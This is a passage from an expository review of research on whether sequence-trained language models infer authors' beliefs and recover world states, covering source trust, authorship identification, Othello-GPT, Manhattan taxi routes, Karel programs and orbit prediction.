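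### Trusting some sources more than others

A model might also learn different amounts from different sources. Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, using Pythia 2.8B, a text-only model. They replaced the names of famous people with meaningless aliases and trained the model on questions and answers about them, such as one saying that "xyz" was a queen. Separate documents defined each alias, for example by saying that "xyz" was Cleopatra. Each definition began with one of two random strings, the first used only for definitions that agreed with the answers and the second only for definitions that didn't.

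The researchers then trained the model on definitions of new aliases, with no questions. It learned to predict definitions carrying either string equally well. But it answered questions about the new aliases better when their definitions had carried the reliable string. The difference was small but held up over 20 runs. Among models of different sizes, it became noticeable at about a billion parameters.

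This result is surprising because nothing in the second stage rewarded the model for treating the strings differently. However, definitions with a new string that the model had never seen also did better than those with the unreliable one. Part of what the model learned may therefore have been to ignore a bad source, so the result doesn't quite show that it learned to trust a good one. A source counted as reliable here if it agreed with the other documents. If the questions and answers had all been false, the same training would have favoured a source that repeated the falsehoods.

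Models don't always weigh sources in the prompt sensibly. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that models faced with conflicting claims clearly prefer the source with the better reputation. But in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), researchers told two models that a predictor had chosen a particular answer to a multiple-choice question with four options and was right 25% of the time. This is no better than guessing, so the models should have ignored the predictor. Both moved substantially towards its answer, even when told that it was never right, which should have made them rule that answer out.

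Andreas suggested that models might get better at inferring authors' beliefs and goals if even a small number of documents were labelled with them. Later work has tested simpler labels that identify where a document came from, with mixed results. In *Beyond URLs* (2025), a model trained on 60 billion tokens, with each document's web address placed in front of it, matched one trained on 100 billion tokens without addresses. Coarser labels made no noticeable difference. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) suggests that addresses help by grouping documents by source or topic, and tentatively proposes that models learn to give more weight to useful sources.

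But labels can also make a model worse at inferring the source when the label is missing. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) showed this in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* with strings of symbols from 32 artificial grammars. Five yes-or-no labels identified the grammar, and some models saw one or more of these labels on half their training strings. The researchers then gave the models the start of an unlabelled string and measured how often they completed it grammatically.

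| Labels seen in training | After 5 symbols | After 10 symbols | After 25 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% |
| Three | 7% | 88% | 88% |
| All five | 0% | 74% | 83% |

After five symbols, probes on the models trained with three or five labels identified the grammar at about chance accuracy. This is likely because a model that is often given the label has less need to infer the source from the text. If so, the lack of author labels in ordinary documents, which sceptics see as a handicap, is part of the reason a model learns to infer the author.

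### Thousands of possible authors

The artificial experiments made the inference easy. The hidden trait usually had only two or three possible values, and it affected the text repeatedly. Repetition matters a lot, since an ideal reader of Andreas's encyclopedia would identify the author's type only two times in three from a single proposition. The researchers also knew the right answer in advance, so they knew what to train a probe to find. Finding such a trait in a model shows that next-token prediction can teach a model to infer it, but not which of the many traits of real authors a model infers when no one has tested for them.

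Recent models can distinguish far more than three authors. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) used 15,136 reviews that 3,342 researchers wrote for a machine learning conference in 2020. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names were ever public. Given one review, with no web access and no list of candidates, Claude Fable 5.2 named the right person 55% of the time, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so 5% of the time.

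These models have had extensive post-training, so the result doesn't purely reflect what they learned from documents. Still, published work seems to be the only place a model could have learned how thousands of researchers write. Accuracy was much higher for familiar authors. Claude Opus 5.5 named the writer of 92% of short stories by authors it rated very familiar, and of fewer than 2% of texts by people it rated entirely unfamiliar. Some of the skill seems to come from reasoning before answering. With more reasoning, Fable 5.2's accuracy on Reddit users it rated a little familiar rose from 8% to 38%.

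Recognising a familiar author is different from inferring what a stranger is like. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports that six leading models misjudged authors' ages, although it used only three texts. An author's name can be evidence of their beliefs, though it doesn't establish them. A model that recognises a reviewer, for example, can draw on whatever that person has written elsewhere about the same method.

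A model may also represent something about an author that its answers don't reflect. *Represented but misread* (2026) looked at whether models distinguish human writing from AI writing. Probes could separate the two using the models' activations, but several models leaned towards the wrong answer when asked directly. The probes had probably not found a general concept of authorship, because the information they used was largely ordinary word choice and style, and features that marked AI writing in one collection could mark human writing in another. A model that answers a direct question wrongly may still use this information when it continues a text, which is what Andreas's second claim is about.

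### When a liar and a sincere believer write alike

Suppose two people advertise used cars as accident-free. One believes this, and the other knows it is false. Both want the reader to think the car is undamaged, so they have the same communicative intention but different beliefs. If their advertisements are identical, no reader can tell which seller wrote which. A model can at best estimate how common each kind of seller is.

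Small differences between what liars and honest sellers write help only a little in telling them apart. Suppose 10 sellers in 100 are lying, and 60% of the liars leave out the car's repair history, compared with 40% of the honest sellers. Of the 42 advertisements without a history, 6 are by liars, so the omission raises the probability of a lie from 10% to about 14%.

Real differences between honest and deceptive writing may be even smaller. In *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025) asked people to argue for a given statement and report whether they believed it. An argument counted as deceptive if its author didn't believe the statement, even if the statement was true. Earlier studies had linked lying to clues such as less detail and fewer uses of "I", but these clues had almost no relation to deception in the new arguments. Classifiers, including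 large language models, that did well on older datasets performed close to chance on this one.

The language models called most of the arguments honest, and larger models were no better. The models often explained their answers by pointing out that an argument was factually correct. They confused what is true with what the author believes, which is the distinction the task was meant to test.

This evidence comes from short texts whose authors had little to lose, so it doesn't show that lies never leave traces, or that a model would miss them in longer documents. The crooked seller might avoid a buyer's question later in the same conversation, or admit the crash in a message to a friend. A corpus that included such conversations would give a model some way to tell the two sellers apart.

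A model could also learn from other people's documents, such as court judgments and mechanics' reports, how often advertisements like these are false. It could then infer that some sellers lie without being able to identify which ones. But if two kinds of seller wrote the same things in every situation, and nobody else wrote anything that distinguished them, the sceptic's strong claim would be true of that pair.

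## Experiments with game moves and taxi routes

When authors can be mistaken or dishonest, it is hard to tell whether a model has learned about the world or only about what people say. Some researchers avoid this problem by leaving out the authors and using a small world whose rules they know completely, such as a board game. They collect or generate many sequences of moves, train a model from scratch to predict the next move, and check whether the model has recovered the state of that world, which the sequences never show.

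The researchers know the true state after every move, so they have correct answers to train a probe on. The model also starts with random weights and trains only on the moves, so it can't have learned the rules from a manual or a forum.

### A board the model never sees

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) used the game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. If a row reads black, white, white, empty, Black can play on the empty square and turn both white discs black.

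The record of a game lists only the squares played, in order. It doesn't give the colours of the discs, which can change many times. To work out which moves are legal, a reader has to know the discs' current colours, which depend on the whole game so far.

Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games in which a program chose legal moves at random. Each square was an arbitrary token, so the input didn't specify which squares were neighbours, or that there was a board. In new games, the move the model rated most likely was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network.

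The model couldn't have memorised all possible games, because there are far too many. Li and colleagues also trained another model, leaving out every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, a quarter of all possible games. This model's error rate was still only 0.02%. Different games can lead to the same board, so some of the test positions may also have come up in its training games, though the training data contained only moves.

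The researchers then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Non-linear probes misclassified 1.7% of squares, compared with 26.2% when the network was untrained.

To find out whether the model used this information, the researchers changed its activations until the probe's output for one square was a different colour. They then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Over 1,000 positions, the predictions contained 0.12 errors on average, compared with 2.68 when the activations were unchanged.

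The intervention also worked on 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, where the model averaged 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 without it. The training games contain no examples of what follows such a board, so the model must have been applying something like the rules of Othello to the board represented in its activations.

### "Mine" and "yours"

Linear probes did much worse, misclassifying at least 20% of squares, so Li and colleagues concluded that the model represented the board non-linearly. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that the choice of labels had caused these errors. When each disc was labelled as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), instead of as black or white, the accuracy of linear probes on the same model rose from about 75% to 99.6%.

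This is because the same rule applies to both players: whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player making it. A model that predicts moves for Black and White in turn can therefore use one rule for both if it represents discs as "mine" and "yours". But "mine" switches between black and white each turn, and a linear probe for black can't account for the switch because it gives the activations the same weights on every turn.

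With the new labels, the researchers could change a disc's owner by adding a single vector to the activations at each layer. This left 0.10 errors per position, about as few as Li and colleagues' more complicated method. They could also erase a disc, which left 0.02 errors. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) independently found the same linear code in a model they trained themselves.

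A probe can fail because researchers are looking for the wrong variable. There were only a few sensible ways to describe a disc in Othello, but nobody has a short list of the things a language model might represent about an author.

High accuracy can mislead too, because much of the board is easy to predict. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares the Othello probes with a simplified board on which no disc ever changes colour. The linear "mine" and "yours" probe closes 92% of the gap between the simplified board's accuracy and perfect accuracy. Since the probe is right about 99% of the time, the simplified board must be right for close to 90% of squares.

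Hazineh and colleagues also trained a model with only one layer, which predicted legal moves about 95% of the time. A linear probe could recover about 91% of the board from its activations, but changing the board in those activations didn't change the model's predictions in the expected way. They concluded that the small model encodes the board without using it. But ignoring colour changes gives an accuracy so close to 91% that the small model may hardly have encoded the changes at all. A model with four layers did use its encoding of the board.

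### Other methods and other models

Even the full model doesn't always rely on its internal board. Nanda and colleagues checked at which layer the correct board and the correct legal moves first appeared. From about the middle of the game, the legal moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board, and this became more common towards the end. Most empty squares are legal moves late in the game, so a simpler rule may be enough to find them. But interventions on the internal board still worked in late positions, so the model probably combines several methods.

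Its predictions also get less reliable late in the game. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) added up the probabilities the model gives to all illegal moves, instead of checking only its first choice. The total was low for most of the game but rose to 7.1% by move 58.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the training with seven types of model, including GPT-2, Llama 2 and Mistral. When trained on all the random games, every type predicted an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time. Earlier training on ordinary language didn't help much and often made the results worse. Predicting two moves in a row was harder, with error rates between 2.8% and 6.2%.

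Yuan and Søgaard also matched the activations of one model to those of another and found similarities between about 69% and 97%. They consider this stronger evidence for a learned board than the earlier probes. The models had evidently learned similar things, but comparing them with each other, rather than with the board, can't show that what they learned was correct. Each had also seen only 20,000 games, and after that much training on random games, the models still predicted illegal moves 27% to 38% of the time. The low error rates after full training are better evidence that the original result didn't depend on one type of network.

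### Why legal moves are weak evidence

A model can predict legal moves almost perfectly without representing the state of the game. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a version of Connect-4. Players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full, and the only illegal move is to drop a disc into a full column.

A model could ignore the game and give each of the seven columns a probability of 1/7 on every move. If each column holds 1,000 discs, columns are rarely full, so this model would predict a legal move in more than 99% of possible positions. It would get a nearly perfect score on the usual test without any information about the board.

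The test fails because it checks only one move ahead. If one board has 10 discs in the first column and another has 900, the same seven moves are legal on both. The legal moves differ only after 100 more discs go into that column on each board, which fills it on the second. If a world has finitely many states and its description has no redundant ones, the Myhill-Nerode theorem, a classic result in the theory of computation, guarantees that some sequence of moves will distinguish any two different states, though that sequence may be long.

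Vafa and colleagues based two tests on this theorem. They define the boundary B(q₁, q₂) between two states q₁ and q₂ as the set of all move sequences that are possible from q₁ but become impossible from q₂ at the last move. They define a model's boundary, Bₘ(s₁, s₂), in the same way for two move histories s₁ and s₂, counting a sequence as possible if the model gives each move in it a probability above 1%.

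- In the compression test, s₁ and s₂ lead to the same state, so the same sequences should be possible after both and Bₘ(s₁, s₂) should be empty. The researchers sampled 30 continuations from the model after s₁. If the model rejected any of them after s₂, it failed on that pair.
- In the distinction test, s₁ and s₂ lead to different states. Recall is the share of the true boundary B(q₁, q₂) that the model accepts after s₁ and rejects after s₂. Precision is the share of the model's own boundary that really is possible from q₁ and impossible from q₂.

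The Connect-4 model has a recall of zero because it never rejects anything. For the same reason, it would pass every compression test, so neither test is enough on its own.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to models trained on taxi routes. They represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets, and took the start and end points from real taxi rides. Each training sequence gave the starting intersection, the destination and a list of compass directions such as "N" or "SW". The training data included no map and did not name the intersections along the way.

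The researchers generated the directions in three ways and trained separate models on each set. The first set consisted of the shortest routes. The second consisted of routes that would be shortest if street lengths were slightly different, which imitates the effect of traffic. The third consisted of random walks to the destination.

All three models passed the usual tests. Nearly 100% of their top predictions were legal turns, and linear probes recovered the taxi's current intersection more than 90% of the time. The model trained on shortest paths found the true shortest path for 97% of new pairs of start and destination. The models did worse on the new tests. The last column shows how often each model still produced a valid route when the researchers replaced 10% of its turns with the legal turn it rated least likely.

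| Training routes | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid routes with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 6% |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 4% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 100% |

The random-walk model handled detours much better, but when the researchers replaced 75% of its turns, only 51% of its routes were valid.

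Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by each model's routes. They had each model write directions between 6,400 random pairs of intersections. Where a turn was legal, their program drew the real street. Where a turn was illegal, it added a false street, choosing the one that made the most of the following turns legal. Even for the random-walk model, the map contained streets that pointed in impossible directions and would have to pass over other streets.

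To check whether the model had the right map and just made occasional mistakes, the researchers took correct routes, changed turns at random at the same rate as the model's errors, and drew a map from the altered routes. This map was much closer to the real Manhattan than the model's. They concluded that their models were "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City".

This control rules out random, unrelated mistakes, but not the possibility that the model has the right map and loses track of where the taxi is. After losing track once, the model might choose several turns that would be right somewhere else, and the program would draw false streets to account for them.

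### Looking for the map inside the model

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the random-walk model's activations and found that this was largely what had happened.

They first averaged the activations over many visits to each intersection and subtracted the overall average, which gave one vector per intersection. They could then tell where the taxi was by comparing new activations with these vectors. For 99.6% of intersections, this worked on at least 90% of visits.

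To test whether the model used the vectors, the researchers chose pairs of intersections that were each one turn from the same destination but needed different turns to reach it. They subtracted the vector for the taxi's real position and added the vector for the other intersection in the pair. For 94% of the intersections they could test, the model then usually chose the right turn for the new position. In a smaller comparison, this edit succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 8% when they used vectors for random intersections.

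A map has to include the streets between intersections. Beckmann and colleagues therefore trained eight probes, one for each compass direction, to predict from the model's activations which intersection a turn would lead to. They tested the probes on intersections left out of the training. The probes ranked the correct next intersection first for 89.2% of legal turns, compared with 0.03% when the researchers shuffled the answers.

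In another test, Beckmann and colleagues inserted the vector for an intersection, gave the model a turn and measured which intersection's vector grew most. It was the correct intersection for 76.6% of streets. The test worked much less well on two smaller models that followed the streets more reliably. They think this is because it supplies only one earlier position, whereas the models normally use several. They may be right, but the causal evidence is still stronger for the intersections than for the streets.

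The model also represented the direction of the destination. When the researchers removed this information, 99.5% of turns remained legal, but the model reached its most distant destinations only 23% of the time, down from 94%.

### How the model loses the taxi

The vectors for more than 4,500 intersections can't all be at right angles to each other, because about 90% of the variation among them lies in 244 dimensions. When the model represents one intersection, it also partly activates the vectors of others. This is harmless while the signal for the true position is strong. If that signal weakens and there is enough noise, the vector for a wrong intersection can become the most active, and the model may then choose a turn that is legal there but not at the taxi's true position.

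Many such mix-ups have no effect, because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar vectors. If the model confuses two corners where a taxi can go only north or east, its next turn will still be legal. The model also tracks the taxi's location partly from the taxi's recent positions, which often lets it recover from a mix-up.

The map-drawing test made serious mix-ups more likely. The start and destination were typically 32 turns apart, compared with 9 in the training routes. At 5.4% of the model's positions in this test, the taxi had already made at least 60 turns and had at least 20 left, and 57.4% of the illegal turns occurred at these positions. In routes like those in training, such positions made up 0.1% of the total. Forced detours had a similar effect, since they kept sending the taxi away from its destination.

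Beckmann and colleagues tested this explanation by removing the noise from the activations just before an illegal turn. This reduced the probability the model gave to illegal turns by 63% to 90%, depending on the type of failure. In another experiment, they strengthened the signal for the true position after every turn, which raised the share of routes without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3% and success with detours from 63.1% to 71.9%. So errors in tracking the taxi's position explain many of the failures, but more than a quarter of the detours still failed after this change.

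They also found that the model can fail the compression test even when its activations correctly represent the intersection that two routes share. In a sample of 146 pairs of routes, the researchers could identify the shared intersection from the activations every time, even for the 94 pairs that failed the test. The failures came later, while the model was processing long continuations. When the researchers kept the two routes fixed and moved the destination from at most 4 turns away to at least 61, the compression score fell from 0.98 to 0.17.

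### Which conclusions survive

Vafa and colleagues are right that predicting legal moves is weak evidence that a model represents the state of its world, as the Connect-4 example shows, and their models do break down when forced to take detours. But their conclusion that the models are very far from recovering the street map doesn't hold for the random-walk model, whose internal map has errors but contains nearly all the intersections and most of the streets.

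The conclusion largely holds for the two models trained on shortest paths. Beckmann and colleagues ran the same measurements on them, although they didn't trace individual failures in the same detail. Their method could reliably identify only 12.7% of intersections in the model trained on true shortest paths and 17.1% in the one trained with traffic. The probes found the correct next intersection for 23.5% of turns in the first model and 12.2% in the second. But both models represented and used the direction of the destination, which may be enough to predict much of a shortest route.

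Despite these low figures, the activations do contain information about the taxi's position. Vafa and colleagues had recovered it about 91% of the time with a linear probe, and Beckmann and colleagues got 92% with a probe on the model trained on true shortest paths. But edits along that probe's directions changed the model's turns less often than edits with the averaged vectors, which worked only about a third of the time. There is therefore little sign that this model uses a precise map.

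The amount of training doesn't fully explain the difference. The model trained with traffic was the same size as the random-walk model and processed more tokens, about 8.4 billion compared with 4.7 billion, though with more repetition. The kind of route seems to matter too. A driver who always takes the shortest path never turns onto most of the streets they pass, so the training data contain little information about where those streets lead.

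Longer training may help when the routes are varied. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trained smaller models for six passes over the random walks instead of one. Beckmann and colleagues found that an ordinary next-token model from that work completed 77.5% of detours, compared with 63.1% for the large model. Another model, which also learned to predict its own next internal state, did slightly better and gave a more accurate map.

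### From random games to human documents

People don't write at random, so the models trained on purposeful behaviour may be a better guide to human documents. Li and colleagues also trained a version of Othello-GPT on about 110,000 championship games. Its top-ranked move was illegal 5.17% of the time, and non-linear probes misclassified at least 9.4% of squares. Vafa and colleagues gave this model a compression score of 0.00, compared with 0.98 for the model trained on random games. When they replaced 10% of each model's moves with random legal ones, the championship model completed 5% of games without an illegal move, while the random-game model completed 97%.

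Champions avoid bad moves, so their games leave out most of the positions the rules allow. But the random-game model also trained on well over 100 times as many games, which may matter more. When Yuan and Søgaard trained GPT-2 on 200,000 random games, it made illegal predictions 13.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% when they trained it on the full set of championship games. Each model was tested on its own kind of game, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that a model needs a great many games of either kind to learn the rules well.

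These experiments are still evidence against the claim that a model trained to predict sequences can learn only which tokens tend to follow which. Othello-GPT learned to track a board that was never described in its training data, and it applied the rules to board positions that no game could reach. Bender and Koller's Java example involves a similar task, since a model has to infer a program's hidden effects from its text.

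A model can learn from move lists how the squares are related, but not which corner of a wooden board is A1. If you reflected the whole board in a mirror and moved the names of the squares with it, every game would produce the same list. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained a model on both ordinary Othello and a version with scrambled square names. The model's representations of the two boards were almost the same after a rotation, so it had learned the common structure despite the different names.

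Human documents describe a world far larger than Othello or the Manhattan map, where each move has exactly one result. In both of these experiments, the sequence also determines the state. Anyone who knows the rules and the moves can work out the board, and anyone with a map, a starting point and a list of turns can find the taxi. But a news report about a strike leaves out nearly everything about the factory, and even a careful reader can't work it out from the report.

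The original experiments also can't separate facts about the world from patterns in the sequences. Williams's proposed test needs cases where the two differ, as with Sydney and Canberra. The taxi data contain no such cases, because no route uses a street that doesn't exist. If a tenth of the routes came from people who had confused two avenues, a good predictor would have to learn both the real map and the confused one, and infer which one each writer had in mind.

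Chawla and colleagues created a simpler version of this problem. They trained a model on equal numbers of ordinary Othello games and games with a changed rule, under which only the two outermost trapped discs change colour. The same list of moves could lead to a different board under each rule, and the list had no label showing which rule applied. Until a move occurs that only one rule allows, the best prediction weights the legal moves under each rule by the probability that the game follows that rule.

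The model learned to do this. It kept track of both boards, and probes on its later layers recovered the probability of each rule with about 90% accuracy. The researchers could also push the model towards either rule. Before the intervention, among moves that only one rule allows, the model gave 48% of its probability to those allowed in ordinary Othello. Pushing it towards ordinary Othello raised this to 68%, and pushing it towards the other rule reduced it to 1%.

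The model didn't always track both possible boards. In another experiment, the alternative game was so different that its move lists almost never stayed legal in ordinary Othello for long. When the researchers gave the model a list that was legal in both games, it settled on ordinary Othello early. Probes then recovered the ordinary board with about 99% accuracy but the alternative board with only 67%. The alternative was so unlikely that tracking it would hardly have improved the model's predictions. By the same logic, a model might track a common misconception closely but not a rare one.

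A model that tracks two boards is closer to one that can interpret authors with different beliefs, but each list in this experiment followed one set of rules throughout, with no moves misremembered or invented to mislead a reader. Nothing in the lists marked ordinary Othello as the real game and the other as a variant, since both appeared equally often and were equally consistent.

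## Experiments with computer programs and planetary orbits

The Othello and Manhattan experiments mainly tested whether a model tracks a situation. It is harder to tell whether a model has recovered the rules that produced its training data or has learned only enough of the patterns in the data to predict well. Researchers have studied this with computer programs, where the rules determine what each instruction does, and with planetary orbits, where the rule is Newton's law of gravitation.

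### A robot on a grid

Karel is a teaching language in which short programs steer a robot around a grid with obstacles. *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2023) used five of its instructions: move forward, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick up a marker. Jin and Rinard generated 500,000 random programs of six to ten instructions and ran each one on five random 8 × 8 grids. Each training document contained the five grids before and after the program ran, written with one token per square, followed by the program.

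The documents showed where the robot started and finished, but not what happened in between. If a program began "move, turnRight, move", a reader could not see that the robot was facing an obstacle after the second instruction.

Jin and Rinard trained a transformer with 350 million parameters to predict the next token in these documents. They then gave it 10,000 new sets of grids and had it write a program for each. By the end of training, 92.4% of its programs turned all five starting grids into the correct final grids. Some of the tasks came from programs of one to five instructions. The training data contained no programs that short, so the model couldn't have memorised them.

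As the model wrote each instruction, the researchers ran the unfinished program to find the robot's true state. They trained probes to predict three facts from the model's activations: the robot's direction, its position relative to the start, and whether it faced an obstacle. The combined accuracy score for all three was 63% for a linear probe and 82% for the most powerful probe.

For the first half of training, the model wrote repetitive programs and about 10% were correct. At one point it responded to every task with nine instructions to pick up a marker. Its programs then became more varied, and in the last quarter of training the share of correct ones rose from 25% to over 90%. The probes' scores were lowest just after the halfway point and then rose along with the share of correct programs (R² = 0.90 for the linear probe).

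### Did the probe run the program?

The activations might have held only the starting grids and a list of the instructions so far. A probe trained on the correct states could then have learned to run the program itself. To test this, Jin and Rinard changed the meanings of the instructions and trained new probes on the same activations. One version swapped left and right, and the other changed all five meanings, so that "turnRight", for example, moved the robot forward. If the activations held only the grids and the list, the new probes should have done about as well as the old ones.

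| Probe | Original meanings | Left and right swapped | All meanings changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One hidden layer | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

Every probe did worse with the new meanings, so Jin and Rinard rejected the idea that the activations held only a list. The swap is a fairer comparison than changing all the meanings, which makes four of the five instructions turn the robot instead of two, so that any probe has more trouble tracking its direction. With the swap, the most powerful probe lost only 1.7 percentage points. Even that loss may have arisen because the text shows where the robot finishes under the original meanings, which gives the original probe an extra clue.

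The model probably does represent something about the robot's state, but a powerful probe can evidently compute much of that state itself. Unlike the Othello interventions, the experiment changed what the probes had to predict, not the model's activations, so it is weaker evidence that the model uses the state to choose its next instruction.

### From source code to what code does

Bender and Koller claimed that a model can't learn what code does from source code alone, and that unit tests would help only a model equipped to interpret them. Jin and Rinard's grids work like unit tests, and their model was an ordinary transformer with nothing added to interpret them. Their result is therefore evidence against the claim that a model needs to be specially equipped to learn from unit tests.

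Jin and Rinard's experiment doesn't refute the claim about source code alone. If they had left out the grids and chosen every instruction at random, the programs would have looked the same whatever the instructions did, and the sceptic's strong claim would be true of that corpus. Programs written by people contain more information about what the instructions do, because people choose instructions for their effects. For example, a programmer would rarely write "turnLeft" right before "turnRight", and a model could learn from this that the two together are pointless, though it might still be unable to tell which one means turning left.

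Developers now often add the missing information by training models on traces, which are step-by-step records of what happens when a program runs. *CodeAlchemy* (2026) describes next-token prediction on code as a "sparse signal for program semantics", since a line such as x = foo(y) doesn't show what values x can take. To address this, it pairs 1.3 million programs with traces. According to *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter model trained on traces from over 120 million functions can reliably predict the execution of Python programs line by line.

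Traces are text, so a text-only model can learn from them, but they make the task much easier than Jin and Rinard's. *Debugging code world models* (2026) points out that a trace that records the full state after every operation reduces a long calculation to a series of single steps. Without these intermediate states, transformers often learn to follow short runs but fail on longer ones.

### Testing how a model extrapolates

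Vafa, Chang and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the taxi experiment, developed a test for whether a model has learned rules, which examines how the model extrapolates rather than its activations. They describe it in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025); a foundation model is one that developers train once and then adapt to many tasks. A few examples never determine the right answer in new cases, so a learner has to extrapolate, and the kinds of pattern it tends to extrapolate are its inductive bias. If training on orbits has taught a model Newtonian mechanics, it should extrapolate in a Newtonian way from a few examples of a new physical quantity.

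The simplest version of this inductive bias probe is for worlds with a finite number of states:

1. The researchers label each state 0 or 1 at random. Any two histories that lead to the same state get the same label.
2. They fine-tune a copy of the model, which means training it further, on 100 labelled histories.
3. They record the labels that this copy predicts for other histories.
4. They repeat the process with 100 random labellings, each time starting from the original model.

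Let φ(x) be the state that history x leads to, and m(x) the label that a fine-tuned copy predicts for it. The probe yields two scores:

- respecting states: P(m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′))
- distinguishing states: 1 − P(m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′))

The researchers rescale both measures so that 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. A model that gave every history the same label would respect states perfectly but fail to distinguish them.

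They first applied the probe to a marker that moves left, moves right or stays put on a line of up to five positions, and then to Othello. The models' preferred next moves were legal 100% of the time on the line with five positions and over 99% of the time in Othello. The table compares models trained on move sequences with untrained networks of the same design. An LSTM is a type of recurrent network.

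| World and network | Respecting states, untrained | Respecting states, trained | Distinguishing states, untrained | Distinguishing states, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line, transformer | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Line, LSTM | 0.46 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Othello, transformer | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.62 |

Scores were high on lines with fewer positions and fell as the number of positions grew. In Othello, training on games made the transformer worse at distinguishing boards. This is probably because, as Vafa and colleagues found, the model tended to treat different boards alike if they had the same legal moves. It scored 0.46 at telling two such boards apart, compared with 0.63 for boards with different legal moves.

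These scores are compatible with the results from probes that read the Othello board almost perfectly, because a model can represent the board without relying on it when it learns an arbitrary new task. Learning random labels is also an unnatural task. Two boards that differ by one disc will have similar activations, so a fine-tuned network will tend to give them the same label even if it represents every disc, and this lowers its score.

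Training on games helped a lot on more natural tasks. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a transformer to judge which colour had more discs, it was right 95.6% of the time if it had first learned to predict moves and 75.4% if it hadn't.

### Accurate orbits and wrong forces

For the main experiment, the researchers simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a sun and up to ten planets. Each training sequence listed the positions of these bodies at regular intervals of a week or six months. The researchers divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a token. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next token, using 20 billion tokens of data.

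The model predicted orbits in new solar systems extremely well (R² above 0.9999). Even a hundred steps ahead, its mean squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming the planet hadn't moved.

In Newtonian mechanics, the state consists of the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Because this state is continuous, Vafa and colleagues adapted their probe by fine-tuning copies of the model on simple functions of the state. The copies often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar states.

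They then tested a quantity from the law itself. The force between a sun and a planet with masses m₁ and m₂ at distance r is

F = G · m₁m₂ / r²,

where G is a constant, and it pulls the planet towards the sun. The researchers fine-tuned the model on the true forces at 1% of the points in our own solar system's orbits and had it predict the rest. Many of its predicted forces had the wrong size or direction. A simple method that looked up the most similar known states did well with the same examples, so they contained enough information for a learner that had the right state.

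Next, the researchers fine-tuned the model to predict only the size of the force, using thousands of solar systems. They fed its predictions to a symbolic regression program, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got a different formula each time, including

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁).

With the look-up method's predictions, the same program found Newton's law in all five samples.

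Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. But symbolic regression returns its best formula even when no good one exists. Under the first formula above, the force varies by less than a factor of two, whatever the mass, so it is a poor candidate for a law the model was using. The formulas are better evidence that the model's predictions followed no simple law than that the model had a different law for each sample.

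A light planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so the model may have been unable to infer the mass from positions. The researchers allowed for this by including two true forces from each test system in the fine-tuning data. They also trained another model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where each visibly moves the other. The forces it predicted gave the formula F ∝ m₁/eʳ, which is also wrong.

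### Changing the data and the network

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to the way coordinates were turned into tokens. A model starts with no information about which of the 7,000 bins are neighbours, just as Othello-GPT started with no information about which squares were. In the model that Vafa's group had released, Liu and colleagues could recover a coordinate only roughly from its token's vector (R² of about 0.86), so a circular orbit came out as a blurred cloud. Without an accurate position for a planet, a model can't calculate its distance from the sun or the force that depends on that distance.

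They therefore trained small transformers on a simpler set of orbits, with positions as ordinary numbers instead of tokens. Small errors now built up quickly and often sent the planet into the sun or off to infinity. Adding noise to the training positions largely fixed this.

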